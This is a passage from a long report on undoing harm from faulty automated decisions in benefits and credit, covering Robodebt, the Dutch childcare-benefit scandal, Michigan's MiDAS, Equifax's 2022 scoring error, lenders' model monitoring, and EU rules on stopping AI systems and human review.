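Australia also made people register for the new settlement, which it had not done for the first one. The 125,000 who registered are at most 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the others may not have wanted to revisit the matter, but people who had moved or no longer opened government letters could easily miss the deadline. The government can identify from its records who lost money, so it could have paid A$1,750 automatically wherever it had valid bank details. People with larger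 losses could then have asked for an assessment. This would have cost more in compensation, but it would have reached people who did not respond. The scheme for the 964 Australian job seekers left out such people too.

### What compensation could not restore

Refunds and debt relief return money, but sometimes too late to prevent other losses. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a case that a court in The Hague decided in November 2026. The tax authority had reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 of a mother's childcare benefit over eight years, some of it rightly. From 2017, creditors took part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the government did not dispute. She eventually received €197,092, but said it all went on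 debts.

Her three children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each from a scheme for victims' children. The court held that the government was also liable to them for their own losses, because it should have foreseen the harm to the family and had taken too little account of the children. The three children still have to show which losses the benefit debts caused, since there were signs that other family problems had affected them too. The court considered the case exceptional, so the ruling does not automatically help others.

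That difficulty arises with most of the irreversible harm. A family in debt may lose its home because of the tax authority's demands, because of a divorce or redundancy, or because the demands made an existing problem worse. Divorce or redundancy can also cause someone to fall behind with paperwork, so lost homes would be more common among affected families even if the demands had no effect. Researchers therefore need to compare these families with similar ones who did not face such demands, although a court can examine a single family's history.

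The most painful example is the removal of children from their families. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were taken into care between 2015 and 2020, but it could not tell from that count how many removals the benefit debts had caused. When it later compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more common. That comparison measures an average effect, so debt may still have led to removals in particular families.

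Reviewing the individual files could help to find those families. The government had promised to do this, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it was not going ahead for the time being. The programme also interviewed a mother whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family, although the family cannot recover the time they spent apart.

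There is even less evidence about education. The Dutch government has no figures on how many victims' children left school early or fell behind, because the recovery agency has no legal basis for exchanging data with the education authority. The ministry adds that such figures would not show whether the scandal was the cause.

In Australia, Beach found many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim. Under the settlement, someone close to a person who died can claim compensation if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The debt need not have been the only cause, but a grieving relative still has to prove several causal links. People who became mentally ill because of their own debt can receive up to A$50,000 for the illness. The judge said that no sum could be adequate for the suffering.

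### What to record when making a decision

How much an agency can undo depends on what it stored when it made the decision. The Australian and Dutch cases suggest that it needs at least four kinds of record.

| Record | What it allows the agency to do later |
|---|---|
| The inputs, with their source and the period they cover | Recalculate the decision without asking the person for old documents |
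| The version of the rule, and whether a person or the computer applied it | Find everyone affected by a faulty rule |
| The notice, with its exact text, date and address | Find people who could not have understood or answered it |
| Everyone who received the decision or acted on it | Tell them that it was wrong and stop its further effects |

Inputs need to include more than a total. In the worked example of averaging, the annual income was correct, but the department lacked the income for each fortnight. If the agency never collected the information the law requires, its stored inputs will at least show that it had no basis for the decision.

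The rule version matters most for finding the people affected. The Robodebt settlement sorts claimants by whether the department calculated their debt by averaging, recalculated it later or used income details the person had supplied. If the department had not been able to tell these groups apart, someone would have had to examine hundreds of thousands of files. New Zealand's benefits ministry had to examine 51,000 files because it could not search for forms that had arrived on time.

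A look-back in Michigan showed why the record should also state who made each decision. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse claimants of fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found about 85% of them wrong. Of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong, which is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The difference suggests that staff prevented some errors, although they may also have handled different kinds of cases. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had found 93% wrong, so a partial look-back can give a misleading figure. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

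Notices help settle disputes about whether a person had a fair chance to respond. If the agency cannot show what it sent, it must either believe everyone who says they received no warning or reject some people who are telling the truth. Either choice can be expensive. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) describes a Dutch family that received almost €700,000 before a court concluded, based on what is now known, that they had not been victims of the scandal.

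An agency needs a list of everyone who receives a decision so that it can tell them if the decision was wrong. A false debt may reach a debt collector, an employer who has to deduct it from wages, and other benefit offices that offset it against their own payments. In the Hague case, the deductions from the mother's wages ended only in 2022, two years after the recovery operation began. Without such a list, the agency has to rely on the victim to contact each recipient. The same problem arises when a lender has already used a credit score by the time someone corrects it. The agency should also record every sum it takes and when, so that it can refund the money with interest.

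The Dutch recovery agency had to reconstruct much of this afterwards. Its staff assemble each parent's file from several computer systems, and a file can run to more than a thousand pages. In 2025, the agency took an average of 91 days to remove other people's details from a file and hand it over. If officials find no record that the authority accused a parent of intent or gross negligence, the parent can ask for another search but has to suggest where to look, such as in a particular year. The agency now uses its own algorithms to help determine who qualifies for its schemes, and logs their results and any corrections.

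Agencies also have to keep these records for a long time. The last Robodebt payments will come 13 years after the scheme began, and the Dutch scheme for children covers families affected as far back as 2005. Long storage is risky because staff can misuse old data or an attacker can steal it. An agency could reduce these risks by keeping the records for look-backs separate from those its staff use every day and logging who opens them. Staff making new decisions should not have access to details that the agency had no right to use, such as nationality in a risk score. But if the agency deletes every trace of those details, it may be unable to find the people it discriminated against.

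## Credit: wrong scores at Equifax, and what a lender can pause or reverse

For about three weeks in spring 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax sold lenders credit scores calculated with faulty code. It fixed the code in April, but it did not start telling lenders until May and did not notify the people whose scores were wrong. By then, an applicant refused because of a wrong score might have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. A lender that doubts its own scoring model can switch it off sooner, but it then needs another way to decide applications, and it may never learn which of its refusals were mistakes.

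### A fixed date in the scoring code

Credit bureaus gather records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders, employers and landlords. Equifax, one of these bureaus, calculates attributes from the records, such as the age of a person's oldest account. A scoring model such as FICO uses the attributes to calculate a score, usually between 300 and 850. People with higher scores are more likely to get a loan, and at a lower interest rate.

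The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, later investigated what went wrong. According to its *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on its scoring server on 17 March 2022. The server then used a fixed date for some attributes that should have depended on the current date. The CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, adds that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

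Suppose the fixed date was a year ago, and a scoring model counts missed payments from the last 24 months. A man who missed a payment 30 months ago should no longer lose points for it, but the payment was only 18 months old on the fixed date, so his score is too low. A woman who applied for four loans last month would normally lose points, but her score is too high if the code leaves out applications made after the fixed date.

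Equifax told the mortgage company Fannie Mae that the error might have affected about 12% of scores (Fannie Mae, *Equifax Coding Error*, 2022). Most of the changes were small. In August 2022, Equifax (2022) announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB later reported that 139,000 people's scores had fallen by at least 25 points and more than 600,000 people's by at least 10. Equifax had counted shifts in both directions, so if the figures cover the same people, up to 160,000 may have had scores at least 25 points too high.

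An error of 25 points matters most near a lender's cut-off. If a lender requires a score of 660, it will refuse someone whose correct score is 675 but whose reported score is 650. A drop from 800 to 775 may change nothing. Equifax expected that only a small number of people had received a different decision, but it could not determine the number alone, because each lender sets its own cut-off and also considers other factors, such as income. The CFPB estimated that thousands of people may have received worse terms.

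### Six weeks before lenders heard

Equifax says it corrected the fault on 6 April, and the CFPB says 8 April. Either way, Equifax stopped it about three weeks after it began, much faster than HMRC or the Australian and New Zealand departments stopped theirs.

Equifax then took about six weeks to warn anyone. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), a trade press article of 27 May based partly on an anonymous source, reports that lenders first heard about the error a week earlier. Equifax was willing to let lenders order a new credit report if they still owned the affected loan, but it was not notifying consumers.

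Equifax needed time to recalculate the scores and find out which had been wrong. But it could have warned lenders in early April that scores since 17 March were unreliable, and they could have reopened refusals that were then at most three weeks old. By the time the warning came, the refusals were six to nine weeks old.

In August, after press reports, Equifax (2022) issued another statement, advising people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender. People with no reason to suspect an error were unlikely to do so.

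### One score, a refusal and a dearer loan

Nydia Jenkins, from Jacksonville in Florida, sued Equifax on 3 August 2022. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2022) gives this account:

1. In January 2022, she received preapproval for a car loan at an estimated $350 a month.
2. In early April, a Toyota dealer refused her the loan.
3. The refusal letter gave an Equifax score that was wrong by 130 points.
4. She borrowed through a "buy now" dealership instead and paid $252 every two weeks.

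That is $546 a month, $196 more than she expected. The two loans may have differed in length or in the price of the car, and no court has tested her account. She is not one of the three plaintiffs who signed the later settlement.

Jenkins could apply for a loan again with a corrected score. But the dealer would not have to repeat the January offer, and Jenkins would still owe the money she had borrowed in the meantime.

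Interest rates also rose that year. In an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2022), two senators and a congressman told Equifax that lenders were reportedly repricing loans or inviting rejected applicants to reapply, but that the applicants now faced higher rates. If a lender wrongly refused someone a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years at 4.5% and approved it two months later at 5.5%, the borrower would pay about $183 more a month, or $66,000 over the term.

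A lender could avoid this by offering the rate it would have charged on the original date, and could try to recover the cost from Equifax. If the seller had already sold the house to somebody else, the lender could not reverse that sale.

Borrowers who already had a mortgage were easier to deal with. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and charges them a fee that depends partly on the borrower's credit score. *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae's letter to lenders, said it would recalculate this fee from the corrected score. Lenders did not have to reconsider their approvals, and Fannie Mae would still buy a loan even if the corrected score was below its minimum. It did not require lenders to pass a lower fee on to the borrower. The procedure did not help applicants whom lenders had refused, because they had no loan to reprice.

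Another Equifax coding error from the same month duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The company fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

### A $100 million settlement in equal shares

Jenkins and others sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In September 2023, a federal court allowed the FCRA claim to proceed but rejected the plaintiffs' negligence claim and their request for an injunction, which could have forced Equifax to change its procedures (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*).

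In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for the wrong scores and for mishandling consumers' disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

In August 2026, the court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement covering about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax still denies that it broke the law. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, almost five years after the error, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, a page by one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

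Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), everyone who submits a valid claim receives an equal share. The lawyers may ask for up to $33.8 million in fees and expenses, which would leave about $66 million before deducting the cost of notices. Each person would get less than $17 if all four million claimed, or about $165 if one in ten did.

With equal shares, people don't have to prove a loss from 2022, for which few would still have evidence. But someone who has paid an extra $196 a month for years gets the same as someone whose score moved by one point. People with large losses can opt out and sue Equifax themselves, which makes sense only if they can show that the wrong score caused a lender to refuse them. Those who do nothing get no money and lose the right to sue.

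### What happens when a lender switches its model off

A lender that suspects its scoring model is wrong can stop lending, go back to an older scorecard, or have staff decide applications themselves.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000. It earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. With its current model, 3% of borrowers default. An older scorecard approves the same number of people, but 4% default. Loan officers are as accurate as the current model but add $60 to the cost of each application.

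| What the lender does | Effect on applicants | Lender's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a sound model running | Quick decisions | $2.01 million |
| Stops lending | Nobody gets a loan, including 5,820 people who would have repaid one | None |
| Uses the older scorecard | Quick decisions, but 60 more creditworthy people refused | $1.68 million |
| Decides by hand | Slower and less consistent decisions | $1.41 million |

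Stopping altogether hurts both sides the most. It can also only be temporary, because US law generally requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If each application takes 40 minutes to decide by hand, the lender needs about 42 full-time loan officers, and few lenders that have automated their decisions will have that many to spare.

The older scorecard is the best option here, but only if it uses data the lender still trusts. In 2022, some lenders had built their own scores from Equifax's attributes, so those scores could be wrong too. A lender in that position needs data from another bureau.

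Mortgage lenders often get scores from all three national bureaus and use the middle one, much like the two-of-three rule for safety sensors. This limits the damage from one wrong score but doesn't always prevent it. If the correct scores are 655, 680 and 690, the lender uses 680. If an error cuts the 680 to 640, the lender uses 655 and refuses an applicant who needed 660.

A lender can also pause only some decisions. It could let the older scorecard approve applicants who pass by a wide margin, and send everyone near the cut-off to a loan officer. That would protect the people most likely to suffer from a small error, and it would take a much smaller team than reviewing every application by hand.

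### Why a doubtful fraud model should hold and not decline

Lenders use separate models to detect stolen identities and fraudulent payments. Fraud is rare, so most of the people such a model flags may be honest. If 1% of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the honest applications will flag 90 fraudulent applications and 297 honest ones. If a fault raises that 3% to 10%, the model will flag 990 honest applications.

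If the lender declines everyone the model flags, all of these honest people lose the loan. If it holds the applications instead, staff can phone the applicants, check their identity and release the honest ones. The hold also keeps the lender from sending money to a criminal, so it limits both kinds of error while somebody looks for the fault.

Holding payments can also harm customers. With the fault, staff have 1,080 cases to check instead of 387, and a long wait has the same effect as a refusal. A customer whose rent payment is held may pay the rent late. A bank should therefore set a time limit for each kind of hold and decide in advance what happens when it expires. It might release small payments to a familiar recipient but keep holding large transfers to a new one, since those are hard to recover.

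A lender should also check which customers its holds affect. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, warn that a fraud model tuned to miss as little fraud as possible, with no limit on false alarms, can decline people from some ethnic groups more often even if it has no data on ethnicity. Other details, such as where people live, can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

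### The population stability index

Lenders already monitor their scoring models against fixed limits. They typically track the share of applications they approve, how often staff override the model and how many new borrowers miss their first payments. They also compare current applicants' scores with those of the people whose data they used to develop the model, often using the population stability index (PSI).

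To calculate it, the lender divides the scores into bands. For each band, *e* is the expected share of applicants, taken from the development data, and *a* is the actual share now. The index is the sum over all bands of:

(a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender uses two bands and expects half its applicants in each, but now finds 60% in the lower band and 40% in the upper one. The lower band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.2), or about 0.018, and the upper band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or about 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04.

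| PSI | Customary reading | Two-band example, starting from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Little change | 60/40 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Some change, worth investigating | 66/34 |
| Above 0.25 | Large change, the model may need replacing | 75/25 |

These limits are rules of thumb. They do not reflect how much harm a wrong decision does, and a lender that exceeds one would normally investigate before switching anything off. A high value can also be a false alarm. For example, an advertising campaign aimed at students would bring in more people with short credit histories, but the model might still score them accurately.

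The PSI would probably have missed the Equifax error. Suppose a lender's applicants had been split evenly between two bands, and the 12% whose scores changed had all dropped from the upper band to the lower one. The split would have become 62/38, which gives a PSI of about 0.06. In reality, most of the changes were too small to move anyone across a given cut-off, and some scores rose while others fell. When equal numbers move in both directions, the PSI does not change.

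Comparing individual scores would have been a much more sensitive check. Before releasing new code, a bureau can run the old and new versions on the same files. If 12% of scores differ, a random sample of 50 files has about a 0.2% chance of missing them all. Equifax made this kind of comparison after the error, when it recalculated past scores to find the people affected.

The PSI also doesn't measure whether borrowers repay. If a factory closes and many people in a town lose their jobs, their scores may stay the same for months while their chance of repaying falls. Lenders therefore compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Aldridge and Krawciw trace banks' current practice to SR 11-7, guidance that two US bank regulators issued in 2011. It called for independent validation, ongoing monitoring and analysis of outcomes.

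They argue that this approach assumes a model behaves the same way from one review to the next, which is not true of a system that keeps retraining itself. Equifax's models had not changed, but the attributes fed into them had, so a bank that reviewed only the design of the scoring model would have found nothing wrong.

### The loans a lender never made

Lenders can compare predictions with outcomes only for the applicants they lent to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

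For example, a model may wrongly rate recent immigrants as bad risks. The lender refuses nearly all of them, so it collects almost no repayment records that could prove the model wrong. If it then retrains the model on its own borrowers, the mistake persists, though the lender's default rate may look excellent throughout.

Benefit agencies can recheck a refused claim more easily than lenders can recheck a refused loan. Entitlement depends on facts that already exist, such as last month's income, while whether someone would have repaid a loan depends on what they would have done after getting it.

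A lender can look at how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere. But those loans often had worse terms. If Jenkins had defaulted on payments of $546 a month, she might still have been able to afford $350.

A better method is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves 100 of its 4,000 monthly refusals at random and 20 of them default. It loses $100,000 on those 20 and earns $40,000 on the other 80, so the test costs $60,000. From this, the lender learns that the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 12% and 28%. The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9%, so on average it was right to refuse them.

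The average can still hide a group that the model misjudges. The lender would learn more by taking most of its test cases from just below the cut-off, where mistakes are more likely, or from groups it rarely approves. Making these loans smaller would reduce the cost.

The 20 borrowers who default are also harmed, because they end up with debts and damaged credit records. The lender should leave out anyone who clearly cannot afford the repayments. It is also uncomfortable to give one person a loan by lottery and refuse another with the same score, though the lender would have refused the second person even without the lottery.

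Random approval takes months or years to produce results, so a lender cannot use it to decide quickly when to pause a model. It can reveal a lasting mistake in a model, but a three-week coding error would be over before the first borrower defaulted.

### Refusal letters and credit-report disputes

A refused applicant in the United States can challenge the information behind the decision in two main ways. The first starts with the refusal letter, known as an adverse-action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any score it used and explain the applicant's rights to get a free report and dispute errors. Someone who gets a loan on worse terms generally receives a notice about the pricing or a copy of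 the score instead.

Jenkins says she discovered the wrong score in such a letter. It may have been the only evidence she could get, because Equifax's error changed scores but not credit reports. If she had ordered her report in May, she would have found nothing to dispute, and her new score would have been correct.

The second way is a dispute, which can help when the report itself is wrong:

1. The person tells the bureau which item is inaccurate or incomplete. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month.
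2. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the company that supplied the information, called the furnisher.
3. The bureau has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime. It must then confirm, correct or delete the item.
4. It has five more business days to send the person the result.

The CFPB found that Equifax's process was almost entirely automated. Furnishers answered with a two-digit code, and Equifax usually accepted the answer without review, even when the person had sent documents that contradicted it. Staff did not look at most documents people uploaded. In some letters, Equifax told people both that an item was accurate and that it had deleted the item.

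Corrected errors could also return. If a lender sold a disputed debt to a new collector, the collector could report it again, and Equifax's system might not recognise it. Equifax could treat repeated disputes about the same item as frivolous.

The CFPB's order requires Equifax to keep each dispute in a single searchable record for three years, which would make a look-back much easier. Equifax must also measure how often each furnisher gives illogical answers or provokes repeat disputes, and identify those whose data it should remove. This is in effect a trip threshold for a data source, although Equifax sets the level itself, within the order's requirements.

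Even a successful dispute changes only the credit file. The person can ask the bureau to notify lenders that recently received the report, but those lenders do not have to reconsider their decisions.

Federal enforcement of these rules has weakened. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the CFPB received a record number of complaints about credit reporting in 2025 while largely suspending new rules and enforcement in this area. The agency dropped six cases and withdrew earlier guidance. In November 2025, the CFPB (2025) also terminated a 2023 order against TransUnion, another national bureau, and waived any alleged failures to comply. As of June 2026, the CFPB's case page showed no such termination for Equifax.

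The statutes remain in force even though the guidance was withdrawn, so people can still sue, as they did over the wrong scores. But US law generally does not give refused applicants the right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, though EU law does for some credit decisions.

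## European Union: the duty to be able to stop a system, and the right to human review

From 2 December 2027, companies that supply AI systems for deciding on benefits or credit in the European Union must make sure the systems can be stopped. Agencies and lenders must suspend a system when they have reason to believe it puts people's rights at risk. EU law already gives many people refused by a computer the right to have a person review their case. A review can correct one refusal, but the system may keep making the same mistake with other applicants. Both stops and reviews depend on staff being willing to disagree with a computer, and the evidence that they will is weak.

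### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems and lists many of them in Annex III. Point 5 of that list, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quote in full, includes:

- systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
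- systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud

The exception for fraud detection covers only credit. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, shows where it draws the line.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | Yes | It evaluates eligibility, even if an official decides |
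| Flags benefit claims for a fraud check | Yes | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Calculates a credit score that an agency sells to lenders | Yes | The agency does not have to make the loan decision itself |
| Monitors existing loans for a bank's internal risk control | No | The bank has already granted the credit |
| Translates a benefit application | No | It only prepares the case for an official |

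A risk score like the one the Dutch tax authority used on parents would therefore probably be high-risk. A bank's fraud model would not be high-risk, although it can also leave an honest applicant without a loan. Even a translation tool can cause a wrongful denial. If it changes "March" to "May" in "I lost my job in March", an official may refuse two months of benefit.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI for comment in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

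The Act also applies only to AI. As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system must meet the Act's definition of AI before it can be high-risk. That definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt divided annual income into equal parts, and New Zealand's benefits computer suspended payments when a due date passed. Neither would probably count as AI, although both harmed thousands of people.

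### A later start, and more time for older systems

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to delay them by 16 months. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, confirms the new date of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how suppliers can comply.

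Many existing systems will have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions a grace period under Article 111. In general, the duties apply to a system already in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to datalawgy.

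A benefit agency could therefore run an older system without a stop button for another 32 months, and a private lender could do so indefinitely if it never changed the system's design much. This gives lenders a reason to put off redesigning old models, including those that most need redesigning.

### A stop button with an undefined safe state

Under the AI Act's rules on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the whole system, for instance with a stop button, so that it halts "in a safe state".

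The provider (the company or authority that develops the system or has it developed) must build in these controls or specify measures for the deployer (the agency or lender that uses the system) to put in place. The requirement to give overseers these controls applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much control is enough is open to argument.

This stop resembles the emergency button in a reactor's control room, which a person has to press. Article 14 sets no threshold at which the system must stop automatically. The system keeps running if nobody intervenes, so the design need not be fail-safe. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as techniques that a provider may use.

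Article 14 does not define "safe state". An engineer could read it as requiring the software to stop without corrupting its records or leaving a payment half made. Under that reading, the system would be in a safe state even if new claimants received nothing.

Spain's AI supervisory agency gives more practical advice in AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide. One of its worked examples is an invented system that proposes how much aid to give families at risk of social exclusion:

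1. The system analyses a family's application and proposes an amount.
2. A public official checks the family's economic and social information, then confirms or changes the amount.
3. The system records both its proposal and the official's decision.
4. If something goes wrong, staff can deactivate the system immediately, and a continuity plan sets out how to restore the process.

AESIA prefers this arrangement to one in which the system decides and an official can reverse the result later, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. The arrangement also keeps officials practised at making decisions, so they could carry on without the system. But the guide does not cover what families should receive until the process is working again.

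That wait could be long if there are too few staff. Suppose ten officials each have 30 hours a week for these cases. If confirming a proposal takes 5 minutes, they can handle 3,600 applications a week. If deciding without a proposal takes 40 minutes, they can handle only 450 once somebody stops the system, and 3,150 families join the backlog in the first week.

Article 14 gives a reason to define the safe state more generously. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to social assistance for people without sufficient resources. A benefit agency acting on this purpose would keep existing payments going during a stop and pay new claimants a provisional amount. There is no comparable right to a loan, so a lender might satisfy the Act by refusing or delaying everyone.

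Agencies and many lenders will be able to record their choice in the assessment required by Article 27 of the Act. Public authorities, and lenders that use high-risk credit scoring, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must include what they will do if a risk becomes real. A European standard on human oversight, still in preparation when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, could also define the safe state more precisely.

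### Who has to act when a system goes wrong

Three further articles of the Act determine who must respond to a fault:

- Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers.
- Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.
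- Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to that authority, generally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died.

The deployer's duty is the most useful one for benefits and credit, because the agency or lender is the first to hear from the people affected. It also requires only a reason to believe there is a risk, while many organisations would prefer to wait for proof. The Australian employment department kept cancelling benefits for almost ten months after its lawyers warned it, a delay it could hardly have justified under a similar duty.

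The AI Act gives no figure for when a risk is serious enough. Its test comes from EU product safety law, under which a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. This test is easier to apply to a toaster that catches fire than to a benefit system that wrongly refuses 3% of claimants, because an agency could argue that its staff made as many mistakes before the system was introduced.

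The definition of a serious incident has a similar weakness. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A credit score that discriminates by ethnic origin could qualify. But national law sets most benefit entitlements, so a simple miscalculation may not breach EU law, even if it affects 100,000 people. The agency would then have to report it only if it led to one of the other harms, such as serious harm to the health of someone who could no longer pay for medicine.

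The 15 days also run from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident, so the period never starts if nobody recognises that a denial was wrongful.

Some agencies develop their own systems, which makes them both provider and deployer. The duty to inform the provider then adds nothing, and the market surveillance authority is the only outside check. Banks can meet their duty to monitor a system by following existing financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate work, but those rules mainly protect the bank from losses, and a bank does not see the loss when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

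An authority that finds a system in breach can order the operator to correct or withdraw it. Data Protection Report notes that market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, well before the high-risk duties start. Anyone can complain to these authorities, but a complaint does not pause the system.

### When a credit score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, gives individuals rights whether or not a system counts as AI. Under Article 22, an organisation may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

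If a lender relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the applicant has the right to ask for a person to intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The lender generally has a month to respond. Benefit agencies usually rely on a law that authorises the automation, so a claimant's rights depend largely on the safeguards in that law.

The word "solely" created an obvious way around the rule. A credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, and the bank could argue that its employee had made the decision.

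The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weight of each factor secret. The referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

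The ruling makes the credit agency answerable for its score, which is useful because the bank may not know how the agency calculated it. But the Court did not say how much a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score clearly does, but this is much less certain for a bank that approves 30 of every 100 after a proper review.

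In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) conclude from the case that a process is still automated when an employee merely accepts the computer's recommendation. That fits the Court's reasoning, though the case was about an outside agency's score. As a similar precaution, the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

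In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

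Such an explanation helps most when the data is wrong. If a woman opened her oldest bank account 15 years ago and learns that she would have passed had it been open for at least five years, she knows the data is wrong. If the data is right but the model unfairly penalises people who have recently moved, she learns why she was refused but not how others were treated.

### The right to a review of a credit check

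The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a stronger right, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm the result. The consumer can:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
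- give their own view
- ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision

The lender must tell a rejected applicant about this right if it used automated processing. But the lender reviews its own decision, and the directive sets no deadline for the review. The loan the applicant wanted may no longer be available when the review ends. The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. An applicant who is refused a mortgage has to rely on the GDPR instead.

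The directive takes effect through national law, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. France did so by ordinance in September 2025. If a country is late, an applicant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank, so people refused credit for the same reason can have a right to review in one country but not in another.

The United Kingdom has moved in the other direction since leaving the EU. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap* describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The strongest restrictions now apply only to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations can make other significant decisions automatically by default, but they must still inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

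The practical difference for a refused borrower may therefore be small if the lender follows the procedure properly. The British rules cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and Sargeant warns that lenders could avoid them by adding a token human check. She also points out that limiting the strongest protection to sensitive data ignores discrimination through ordinary details that act as proxies for it.

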